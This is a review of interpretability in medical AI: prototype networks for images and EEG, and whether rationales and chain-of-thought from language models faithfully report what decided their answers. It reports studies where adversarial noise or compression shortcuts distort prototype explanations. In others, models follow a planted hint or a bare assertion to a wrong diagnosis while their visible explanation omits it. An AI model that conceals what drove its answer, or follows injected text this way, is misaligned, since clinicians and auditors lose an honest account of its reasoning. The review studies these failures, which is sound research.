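The paper on ProtoPMed-EEG describes the model's explanations as having "perfect fidelity" to its decision process. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models for images, lists the usual reasons for calling such models interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The first two follow from the design. Whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the network learned, so developers have to test it for each model.

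The claim of an exact match is correct for the complete weighted sum, because that sum produces the prediction. A nearest-neighbour surrogate is a separate model, so it may give a different prediction from the classifier it approximates.

However, a screen usually shows only part of that sum. ProtoPMed-EEG's interface displays three of the 45 prototypes, each with its similarity, its weight for the predicted class and the product of the two. The other 42 also contribute to the class scores. *A User Interface to Communicate Interpretable AI Decisions to Radiologists*, by Ou, Barnett and colleagues, describes the mammography model's interface, which shows the two most similar prototypes and replaces the numbers with "high", "medium" or "low". These simplifications may suit a busy reader, but they prevent her from checking the addition. One remedy would be to add a line with the combined contribution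 of the prototypes not shown.

The highlighted region is also approximate. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) describes enlarging the coarse grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and drawing a box around the highest values. In a 7 by 7 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A cell's embedding can also depend on pixels well outside that square, because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. A box around a lesion's edge therefore does not prove that only the edge affected the score.

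The most important gap is that a small distance, as with retrieved cases, does not show what two patches have in common. The ragged-border prototype's distance of 0.05 could come from a similar outline or from the same slight blur. The network that produces the embeddings is as hard to interpret as any other deep network, and only the steps after it are readable.

ProtoPMed-EEG's developers acknowledge that only the model's final steps are interpretable, so a clinician must still infer how much qualities such as amplitude or the distance between peaks counted towards the similarity. Gallée and colleagues (2025), in *Proto-Caps*, make the same criticism of ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses the problem by adding a method for explaining the prototypes, which suggests that showing them was not enough.

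### When the model and a person disagree about similarity

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argued that a displayed match helps a reader only if the model and the reader find the same patches similar. They tested this assumption with two experiments on ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

In one experiment, researchers altered each pixel in photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, aiming to move a prototype's best match to an absurd place while the network still recognised the species. In one example, the network first matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. After the change, which a person could not see, it matched the prototype to the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity score.

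Hoffmann and colleagues then tried to use specially designed noise to move any of the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93% with another. The experiment shows how little the similarity measure constrains the explanation. It does not estimate how often a clinical display would go wrong, because such noise is unlikely to occur by accident in a hospital.

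Their other experiment is closer to ordinary practice, where a dataset might combine images from different sources. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the photographs of 100 of the 200 species and trained new networks on the result. One network correctly classified 80.2% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression but only 44.8% of the uncompressed originals, because it had learned to use the compression as a shortcut. The explanations still showed pairs of matching bird parts and did not indicate that compression had contributed to the match.

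A radiologist might notice a chest drain inside a highlighted box. Compression affects the whole image, so no box can single it out, and a person may see no difference between the two versions. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could have similar effects. They consider the problem more serious in medicine than in bird recognition, where anyone can tell a head from a stomach.

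They also trained one network on deliberately altered images, which reduced the success rate of the first experiment from 99.5% to 34% but lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3%. To counter the compression artefact, they compressed training images at random, regardless of species. This affected accuracy much less, leaving it at 76.3% on the original images, and made the similarity scores steadier, though still not fully stable. Developers can use this remedy only if they know about the artefact in advance.

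Disagreements also arise without manipulation. In a small trial of the mammography interface, readers were confused when the model gave low similarity scores to cases that looked very much alike. They also found circumscribed-margin prototypes that responded to the entire lesion instead of its edge. In some cases the two best matches came from the same patient or even the same image, so the second added little independent evidence.

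The developers of ProtoPMed-EEG measured how often a recording's ten nearest neighbours in the test data had the same majority label. According to the preprint, the average was 71%, compared with 65% for the conventional network they built the model on. For seizures it was only 31%, so on average about seven of a seizure recording's ten nearest neighbours had a different label. The figure depends partly on how common each pattern is, and it measures only whether labels agree.

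### How good are the prototypes in mammography?

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) checked all the prototypes in three models, whereas developers often support a prototype model with a few convincing examples. The team trained the models on a public collection of 3,103 mammograms in which experts had marked and described the abnormalities. The first model was ProtoPNet, and the second, BRAIxProtoPNet++, takes each prototype from a different training image and adds a second network that views the whole image. The third, PIP-Net, is designed to use far fewer prototypes.

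For each prototype, Pathak and colleagues found the ten training images with the strongest matches. They counted the prototype as relevant if at least one of the ten matching patches contained the centre of a marked abnormality, which is a lenient test. They then measured purity, the share of the ten patches that showed the prototype's most common type of abnormality, either a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). The table also gives the overlap between the strongest prototype's patch and the marked abnormality in test images, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The last row gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random malignant image above a random benign one.

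| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes used by the model | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Prototypes contributing to an average prediction | 398 | 400 | 27 |
| Relevant prototypes | 36% | 30% | 28% |
| Purity of relevant prototypes | 37% | 22% | 31% |
| Overlap of strongest prototype with abnormality | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Most prototypes failed even the lenient test. Some showed normal tissue, the edge of the breast or the black background, yet still contributed to the decision. On a second dataset, ProtoPNet learned several duplicate prototypes of the chest muscle. A prototype of normal tissue may be valid, since normal tissue may count against cancer, but a medical reason to use the black background is hard to find. The number of contributing prototypes is also a problem, because nobody can review 398 comparisons for one mammogram.

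The best conventional models reached an AUC of 0.80 on the same images, only slightly higher than the prototype models. A hospital that compared the models by accuracy alone would learn almost nothing about the quality of their explanations.

The low overlap figures should be interpreted with some caution. Pathak and colleagues used patches of a fixed size, so even a well-placed patch would score poorly on a very small or very large lesion. A conventional model that proposes suspicious regions did no better, with an overlap of 0.05 across its six candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) found a higher average of 0.25 in a study of mammograms and images of bowel polyps, but with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the overlap varied widely from case to case.

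### Making similarity easier to check

Ou and colleagues reply that the faults in the mammography model were found because its reasoning was visible. They expect conventional networks to have similar faults that would be far harder to trace. This is a good argument for using prototype models in development and audits. Visible reasoning helps a clinician less, because she has to decide about a patient before anyone has corrected the model.

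The marks on the 30 mammograms teach the model which parts of a mammogram to use, and a radiologist can check the result there. But the marks do not control which property of the marked area the embedding records, so a prototype might respond to the brightness of a spiculated edge instead of its spikes.

ProtoEEG-kNN, a 2025 design, changes the similarity measure itself. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, built it to detect interictal epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal signals between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. The model compares one-second recordings with 37 channels. For each channel, it calculates

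s = λ₁ × s(embedding) + λ₂ × s(range) + λ₃ × s(variance) + λ₄ × s(frequency)

The last three terms compare properties that a reader can measure on the recording, namely its range (the highest value minus the lowest), how much it varies, and which frequencies it contains. A range similarity of 0.96, for instance, means the two ranges differ by 4% of the spread found in the training data. The model learns the four weights, which add up to 1, and a penalty discourages it from relying mostly on the embedding. The model then combines the channels, giving more weight to those in which a conventional classifier finds signs of a discharge.

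Tang and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with this measure, then discarded its learned prototypes. The final model compares a new recording with all 12,411 training recordings and finds the ten most similar. Eight experts had voted on each recording, and the prediction is the average share of "yes" votes among those ten. The ten recordings and their votes account for the whole final step, and they can all be shown on a screen.

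For each of 100 recordings with a clear discharge, four neurologists and a clinical fellow ranked four candidate matches by similarity, without knowing how each had been chosen. The table shows how often each kind of candidate came first.

| Source of the candidate | Ranked most similar |
|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method | 37.0% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10.4% |
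| The ProtoPNet version, with learned prototypes | 5.2% |

The ProtoPNet version was almost as accurate as the final model (80.2% versus 81.2%), but experts preferred a random recording to its best match. The random recording had an advantage because it always shared the label, and a limited set of prototypes cannot include a close match for every shape of discharge. Even so, a model can evidently classify well using comparisons that specialists find unconvincing.

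It is less clear which change improved the matches. Removing the three measurable properties and the channel weights barely changed accuracy, which was 81.1% without them. Tang and colleagues show an example where the matches got worse, but the experts did not rank matches from the reduced versions. The improvement may have come largely from searching all the training recordings.

Proto-Caps shows which attribute each comparison is based on. It classifies lung nodules on CT scans using attributes that radiologists had already rated, such as roundness, sharpness of margin and spiculation. Each attribute has its own embedding and its own prototypes, so the program can show one past nodule similar in roundness and another similar in margin, each with a score. The diagnosis depends on these prototypes. If the program matches a ragged nodule to a smooth one under "margin", a radiologist can identify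 that specific error.

This approach needs attribute ratings for training, which many hospitals do not have. The attribute names may also not fully describe the information the model uses. The model predicts the diagnosis from a 16-number embedding for each attribute rather than from the attribute score alone, so the "roundness" embedding could also contain information about size or texture that the display would not show.

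*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model with prototypes for named findings. A doctor can correct the model by drawing a box and naming the finding inside. Before accepting the correction, the program calculates the average similarity to each finding within the box, and it displays a warning if another finding scores clearly higher than the one the doctor named.

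To test this, Khanbayov and colleagues assigned the wrong finding to some of the boxes in a tuberculosis dataset. The program caught 85.1% of these errors but also flagged 16.4% of the correct boxes. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 3.4%, but the program then caught only 44.5% of the errors. On a dataset with 14 findings, it caught 17.9% at a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The warning also doesn't show whether the doctor or the model is wrong. In the tuberculosis images, the highest point of the model's similarity map fell inside the marked lesion only about 8% of the time, so the model may often be wrong.

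GRAPE also shows why a diagram of a model is poor evidence of how it decides. Its design includes a graph of which findings tend to occur together, but Khanbayov and colleagues report that the graph had no effect on the trained model's output in the version they tested. They have not yet tested GRAPE with clinicians, so it is unknown how often doctors would draw a mistaken box or how they would respond to the warning.

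## Do written rationales report what decided the answer?

A prototype network computes its score from comparisons that a program can display. A written rationale may have a much weaker connection to the prediction, or none, and readers cannot tell this from its wording. The strength of the connection depends on how the program produces the text.

### Four sources of a rationale

Some models give a rationale by copying words from the patient's record. A model that predicts pneumothorax from a referral letter might highlight "sudden chest pain" and "reduced breath sounds on the right". The rationale is most closely tied to the prediction when one component selects the words and another predicts the diagnosis from those words alone. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that select supporting text, treats such rationales as faithful by construction because the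 predictor has seen nothing else. They still don't explain why the first component, which read the whole letter, selected those words. In other designs, the predictor reads everything and a separate method estimates how important each word was, so the highlighted words may have had little effect on the prediction.

Other programs build a sentence from findings that a model has detected. A detector might score "visible lung edge" at 0.94 and "absent lung markings" at 0.90, and a template then turns every finding above 0.5 into a phrase. The sentence explains the diagnosis only if the diagnosis depends on those scores. The mammography model IAIA-BL predicts malignancy from its scores for a mass's margin, so a sentence listing those scores would report inputs to the prediction. If a separate classifier makes the diagnosis without using the scores, the sentence only describes the image. Developers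 can test this by changing a finding's score by hand and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

A program can also pass the case and the finished prediction to a second model, which writes a justification. The justification depends on the prediction but cannot affect it. An audit team can test the second model by giving it the opposite diagnosis. If it writes an equally convincing rationale for "no pneumothorax", the team can learn very little from its rationales about why the classifier chose either answer.

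A language model's own chain of thought is harder to classify. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, computing each from the question and everything it has written so far. If it states its answer first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced that answer. A chain written before the answer is an input to it, but so is the question, and the model may answer directly from the question without using the chain. Only experiments can show how much such a chain influenced the answer.

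### Testing words selected from the record

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for selected text. In both, m is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction, x is the whole record and r is the selected words:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is how much deleting the selected words lowers the probability of the model's prediction, so a high value suggests the model relied on those words. Sufficiency is how much keeping only the selected words lowers that probability. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is better, because it means the selected words are enough to support the prediction.

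Suppose a model reads an emergency department note and assigns a probability of 0.90 to pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. Its rationale is "sudden breathlessness" and "swollen left calf". Removing those words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. Keeping only those words lowers it to 0.84, so sufficiency is 0.06. The rationale does well on both measures, because higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

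Now suppose the note also records that a doctor has started heparin, a drug that treats clots, and that another model gives the same 0.90 with the same rationale. The two symptoms alone again produce 0.84, but deleting them lowers the probability only to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0.02. The probability stays high without the symptoms as long as the note mentions heparin, a shortcut much like the chest drain. Deleting the heparin entry alone might also lower the probability only slightly, say to 0.87, because the symptoms remain. Deleting both lowers it to 0.20. Someone who removed only one item at a time would conclude that neither the symptoms nor the heparin mattered, although together they account for most of the prediction.

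Highlighting that doctors would approve of can fail these tests completely. In one of the benchmark's tasks, a model reads reports of clinical trials and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words with passages that people had marked as evidence. Attention weights, which a network uses to combine its inputs, agreed best with the marked passages, at 0.51 on a scale where random scores reached 0.01. But deleting the words with the highest attention had no more effect than deleting random ones (comprehensiveness of −0.002 for attention and −0.001 for random). Gradient scores, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, barely agreed with the marked passages (0.02), but deleting the words they ranked highest had more effect (0.046). All the effects are small because the model was not good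 at this task.

### Redacting the evidence that a model cites

Tests of this kind are rare for medical language models. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed instruments for scoring clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the least covered of six dimensions. The instruments typically score the quality of the written text or compare it with an expert's reasoning, which measures plausibility. The review's search, which was not exhaustive, found only one clinical study that removed evidence to see whether the answer changed.

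Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran such a test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They used 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Each model chose an option and explained its choice in at most five steps. The researchers then replaced the content of each step in turn with a redaction marker and asked the question again each time.

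Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 2 percentage points from 92% for ChatGPT, 1 point from 86% for Claude and 5 points from 89% for Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the explanations were often unfaithful, and they point out that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. That comparison is weak because the difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's rate of corrected answers is based on the eight questions out of 100 that it originally got wrong.

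The 10% is also hard to interpret. Examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a doctor who had used all of them would usually keep the diagnosis if one were removed, as the second model did in the heparin example. Some steps consist of general medical knowledge, which the model retains whatever is removed from the question. Afolabi and colleagues accept that redacting single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence, and that the redaction marker itself may have affected the answers.

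Five physicians and ten laypeople also rated the same models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, whereas the laypeople found all three models about equally good. These ratings measured only the replies' plausibility.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed mentions of one concept at a time. In one case, a newborn had a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, and the model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the facial features left the answer unchanged, but removing the heart defect changed it. Across the six models, 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

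Removing a concept changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8% of concepts, on average) than when it had been right (21.2%). It also had more effect on models that answered inconsistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Bolla and colleagues take this as a warning that models often reach correct and consistent answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that an uncertain model changes its answer after almost any edit. Their data allow a rough check of this, because they also reworded each question without meaning to change its clinical content.

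| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had identified as important. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the edits differ in size, and the rewording program may have altered some clinical details. A removal test still needs a baseline of this kind, because without one it is impossible to tell how many of the changed answers were due to the missing concept.

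The study also found that two models often choose the same answer but cite different reasons. MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same option 94% of the time, but on average only 9% of the concepts cited by either model were cited by both. A hospital that asks another model for a second opinion should therefore not assume that models that agree on the diagnosis also agree on the evidence.

### Changing the case and reading the new chain

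Redaction leaves a gap in the question. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead changed a clinical detail, asked the model to solve the edited question from the beginning, and read the new chain of reasoning. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever") or reversed a description of severity. If a model's chain follows the evidence, it should mention the new detail, even if the answer stays the same.

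One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer, acetazolamide.

The audit covered 14 models and four sets of medical questions. The researchers had stored only the answers from the three commercial models, so the results on chains come from the 11 open models and 10,615 edits.

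| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| New detail appeared in the chain | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| New detail did not appear in the chain | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The main finding is the 72.9%, which Xu and colleagues call the chain-decoupling rate. It hardly depends on how they searched the chains. Their word-matching rule counted too many chains as containing the new detail, and when they used a language model to match by meaning instead, the rate was 74.3%. The rate varies much more between models, from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B. BioMistral-7B was one of two models whose chains averaged about 21 words, which leaves little room for details of any kind. Without those two models, the rate is 68.5%.

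Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions. For 98.5% of them, both judged either that the original answer still stood or that the case had become ambiguous. An unchanged answer was therefore usually acceptable, so the evidence that the written reasoning is decoupled from the answer has to come from the reasoning alone.

The same finding makes the chain harder to interpret, because a model may reasonably leave a detail out of its explanation if changing it rarely affects the answer. A doctor explaining why a patient needs antibiotics for pneumonia might not mention that he is 75 rather than 40. The frequencies that Xu and colleagues report for each kind of edit imply that about three in five edits changed only the patient's age or sex. Only a contradiction of the question, as in the mountain sickness example, is clear evidence that the chain was not following the case, but the published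 rate of 72.9% also includes chains that left out a detail of little importance.

In one of the audit's two other tests, the researchers damaged the chain by deleting steps, cutting it short, reordering it, changing a number or inserting an irrelevant remark, and then let the model continue from the damaged version. The median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. But the models could repair the chain as they continued, and some of the edits were unlikely to affect a diagnosis, such as an inserted reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic.

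In the other test, nine open models answered with and without a chain of thought. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues take as more evidence that chains contribute little. But with a chain, accuracy was 12.1 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Losses this large show that the instruction to reason step by step affected these two models' answers, mostly for the worse.

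Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not cause the final answer, and "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did cause the answer. A decorative chain might still help a reader check the answer, just as a correct proof is useful even if its author first guessed the result.

It is unclear how far the finding extends to current products. The 11 open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and much more capable models have since replaced them. The test questions are public and may have been in the models' training data, which could explain why a chain reverted to the original wording. Unlike a real patient record, every question also came with a fixed list of answers, and a model can sometimes pick the most likely option without working through the case.

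### Editing the chain itself

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran a more direct test on two models that read images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. The models answered questions about radiology images, and the headline results come mainly from yes-or-no questions. Each model first wrote its reasoning. A language model then changed one clinical detail in that text, such as "left" to "right" or "present" to "absent", and recorded the answer that the edited text implied. The researchers kept only edits that should have reversed the answer.

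They gave the edited text back to the model either as outside evidence or as the model's own reasoning, in which case the model only had to write the answer. The table shows how often the answer changed to the one the edit implied.

| Model | Edited text presented as evidence | Edited text inserted as the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

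This result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, who damaged chains with almost no effect, because the experiments made different changes. When a step is deleted, a model can fill the gap from the question. Changing "present" to "absent" instead gives it a contrary finding, and Bhowal and Mahanta did not let the model write any more text to correct it. Their edits were also close to the answer. If the question is whether a nodule is present, a chain containing that finding practically gives the answer. Their experiment therefore shows that these models can take their answer from their chain, but not that the original chain described why the models detected a nodule.

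The gap between the columns shows that a single figure from such a study can mislead. An auditor who had tested LLaVA-Med only with the edited text as evidence would have concluded that it mostly ignored its reasoning. The source label also had an effect. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in 34.3% of cases when the researchers labelled the text simply as evidence, but in 16.0% when they introduced the same text as the model's own earlier finding.

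Both models were least likely to follow an edit to the written reasoning when it swapped left and right. A report might therefore describe a finding on one side and give an answer that fits the other. Both models followed the written reasoning more when a plain grey image replaced the original, which suggests that their answers normally depend on both the reasoning and the image.

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately with a chain of thought than without one, which is indirect evidence that the chain affects the answer. The pattern held for general and medical models, including closed commercial ones. The paper attributes it to models having trouble seeing the subtle signs in medical images. A chain that starts from a misread image can lead the model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. Such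 a chain may faithfully report what decided the answer even though the finding it describes is false.

### Do models mention a hint that changed their answer?

Tests that remove evidence are hardest to interpret when the answer stays the same. Hint tests avoid this problem by adding something that does change the answer. The researcher then knows one thing that affected the decision and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

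Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each of their 100 questions, stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, but doing so did not prevent it from following the hint. The other two models almost never mentioned it. The researchers searched for mentions using word patterns, so they may have missed subtle ones.

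A line stating which answer is correct looks like an instruction from the person asking, and a model might reasonably defer to it. Misleading text in a hospital is more likely to be a mistaken diagnosis that staff have copied from one note to the next. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared both kinds of influence by adding one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either asserted without evidence that a wrong option was correct or gave a fabricated clinical claim supporting that option.

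The researchers tested GPT-5.4, a commercial model released in March 2026, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Models like these write a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response for the user. OpenAI does not release the full trace of GPT-5.4, so the researchers could read traces only from the open models. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

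| Model | Added sentence | Chose the wrong option it supported | Mentioned it in the visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | False claim | 63% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Bare assertion | 73% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | False claim | 43% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Bare assertion | 62% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claim | 21% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | Bare assertion | 49% | 13% |

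The false claims misled GPT-5.4 much less often than they misled the smaller models, but a bare assertion still led it to the wrong option about half the time. In all three models, the assertion led to the wrong option more often than the false claim did, and it appeared in the response less often. GPT-5.4 chose the named option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, but only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient.

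The reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence far more often than the responses did. For the two open models, it came up in 81% to 98% of traces, even when the response omitted it. A clinician who reads only gpt-oss-120b's response would rarely see it mentioned, although the model had usually written about it in the trace. The visible rationale and the trace are separate texts in such a system, and testing one gives little information about the other.

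A response may also leave out the added sentence because the sentence had no effect on the answer. Among responses that didn't mention it, only 2% to 15% chose the wrong option when the sentence was a false claim, compared with 61% to 88% when it was a bare assertion. A reader who doesn't know what kind of misleading text is in the record can't tell whether its omission from the response means it had no effect.

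Linzmayer and Elhadad then asked a smaller language model to judge from the text alone whether something outside the clinical evidence had steered the answer. They set its threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 5% of unaffected answers. It caught 78% of the steered answers when reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, compared with at most 32% when reading any model's visible responses. The researchers wrote its instructions after studying the same data, so it would probably do worse on new cases. With general instructions, it caught 46% from the same traces. Hospitals therefore have a reason to ask vendors for access to the traces, which providers of the leading commercial models withhold.

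### Is a chain that omits a hint unfaithful?

The hint tests have prompted a dispute over whether chain of thought counts as an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it does not on its own. In their view, a faithful chain has to meet four criteria: each step should make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the chain should include every critical cause, and the reasoning should follow proper standards such as logic. A chain that rationalises an answer taken from a hint fails at least the third criterion, because it leaves out the hint.

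Barez and colleagues also suggest why the problem may persist. A language model processes many things in parallel, but a chain of thought can describe only one line of reasoning at a time. The model may reach the same answer by several routes at once, so that when one fails another takes over. This redundancy would weaken some of the evidence for their view, because deleting a step might change nothing even if the model had been using it. They also acknowledge that an edited chain may be so unlike the model's usual writing that the model behaves unpredictably.

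They are partly concerned with how researchers use chains of thought. They used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and checked the medical ones by hand. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain accurately describing the model's reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits a hint may only be incomplete, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. They ran hint tests on three small language models with general-knowledge questions, and in at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain did not mention it. In another test on the same chains, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. Where the answer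 changed, the chain had contributed to it even though it omitted the hint.

They also generated many chains of thought for each question, on the grounds that a model that sometimes mentions the hint is shortening its account rather than misreporting it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts did little to raise the chance of a mention. These less obvious hints are probably closer to clinical shortcuts, such as a scanner code in the file. A clinician also sees only one explanation, so a mention in another doesn't help her.

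The strongest support for Zaman and Srivastava is evidence that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning doesn't mention it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which the DeepSeek model had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence added to the question. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without that sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the wrong option therefore had to come from the partial trace. When the added sentence made a false claim, the wrong option typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the trace. When it was a bare assertion, the wrong option reached that level nearly three quarters of the way through. The late rise is harder to interpret, because a model may commit to any answer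 near the end of its reasoning, and the researchers had no unaffected traces for comparison.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues do not expect a chain of thought to list every internal computation, and Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. They disagree about what to call a chain that influenced the answer but left out a decisive cause. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. On that view, such a chain is partly faithful, and how much the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know.

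Suppose a language model reads a radiology report that mentions a chest drain and a lung edge. The drain prompts the model to look for a pneumothorax, but its chain of thought mentions only the lung edge. If changing "lung edge visible" to "no lung edge" in the chain reverses the answer, the chain contributed to the decision, and Zaman and Srivastava would be right to object to calling it a mere rationalisation. But an audit team reading the chain would not learn that the drain had prompted the model to look for a pneumothorax.

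## What can a clinician verify from a case and a rationale?

A radiologist can look at the film and see whether there is a lung edge, even if she can't tell whether that edge produced the model's score. The explanation on her screen combines several kinds of claims. She can check some in seconds, but others require data or access she doesn't have. The table separates the explanation from the pneumothorax example into its claims, supposing that it also cites a textbook.

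| Claim | Who can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A lung edge is visible on the right, with no lung markings beyond it | Clinician | Look at the patient's radiograph |
| The older film shows a pneumothorax, as its label states | Clinician in clear cases, otherwise an audit team | Read the older film and compare it with later scans and treatment |
| The older patient is comparable with this one | Clinician, if the display includes clinical details | Compare age, illness, type of radiograph and treatment at the time |
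| The cited fact is true and applies here | Clinician | Open the source and read the passage |
| The findings support the diagnosis | Clinician | Look for other conditions that would produce the same findings |
| The lung edge raised the score | Developer, or an audit team that can rerun the model | Change the finding and compare the scores |
| The films shown are the most similar in the archive | Developer or audit team | Repeat the retrieval without filters and list the cases left out |
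| The model is reliable for patients like this one | Audit team | Compare predictions with confirmed diagnoses for a group of such patients |

### Claims a clinician can check

A named finding is usually the quickest claim to check, provided that the rationale is specific. On a bedside radiograph, a skin fold can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, but lung markings usually continue beyond a fold. A rationale that cites a lung edge with no markings beyond it therefore gives the radiologist two things to look for, and the missing markings help her rule out a fold. "Appearances consistent with pneumothorax" would give her no particular feature to check, so she could not use it to catch an error. When the model's input is text, the clinician can find the cited statement in the record and check that it concerns the right patient and date and that the note doesn't negate it (as in "denies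 chest pain").

Checking a similar case takes longer because the clinician has to judge both its label and its relevance. Her own reading of the older film is only one more opinion, and she may miss the same subtle sign the first reader missed. A label confirmed by a CT scan on the same day deserves more confidence than one copied from the original report, so it helps if the display states where the label came from. ProtoPMed-EEG similarly shows how the experts voted.

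A correctly labelled case may still be a poor comparison. If the older film was taken after a chest drain was inserted, it shows a treated pneumothorax and provides little support for a diagnosis in an untreated patient. The radiologist can notice this only if the display shows the whole film or mentions the treatment. A display that crops the image to the matching region may cut out the drain.

A clinician can check whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the stated fact, and whether that fact applies to this patient. The clinician must also check the diagnosis itself, which may be wrong even if every finding and citation is right. For example, an area without lung markings may suggest a pneumothorax, but a large bulla, an air-filled space in a diseased lung, can look the same. If the patient has severe emphysema, the radiologist has to consider a bulla even if the rationale doesn't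 mention one.

### Claims the display cannot settle

The last three claims in the table concern the model and its data rather than the patient. To test what drove a prediction, a clinician would have to change the input and run the model again, which few clinical displays allow. The clinician also cannot see cases that the program left out, such as those that a same-label filter removed.

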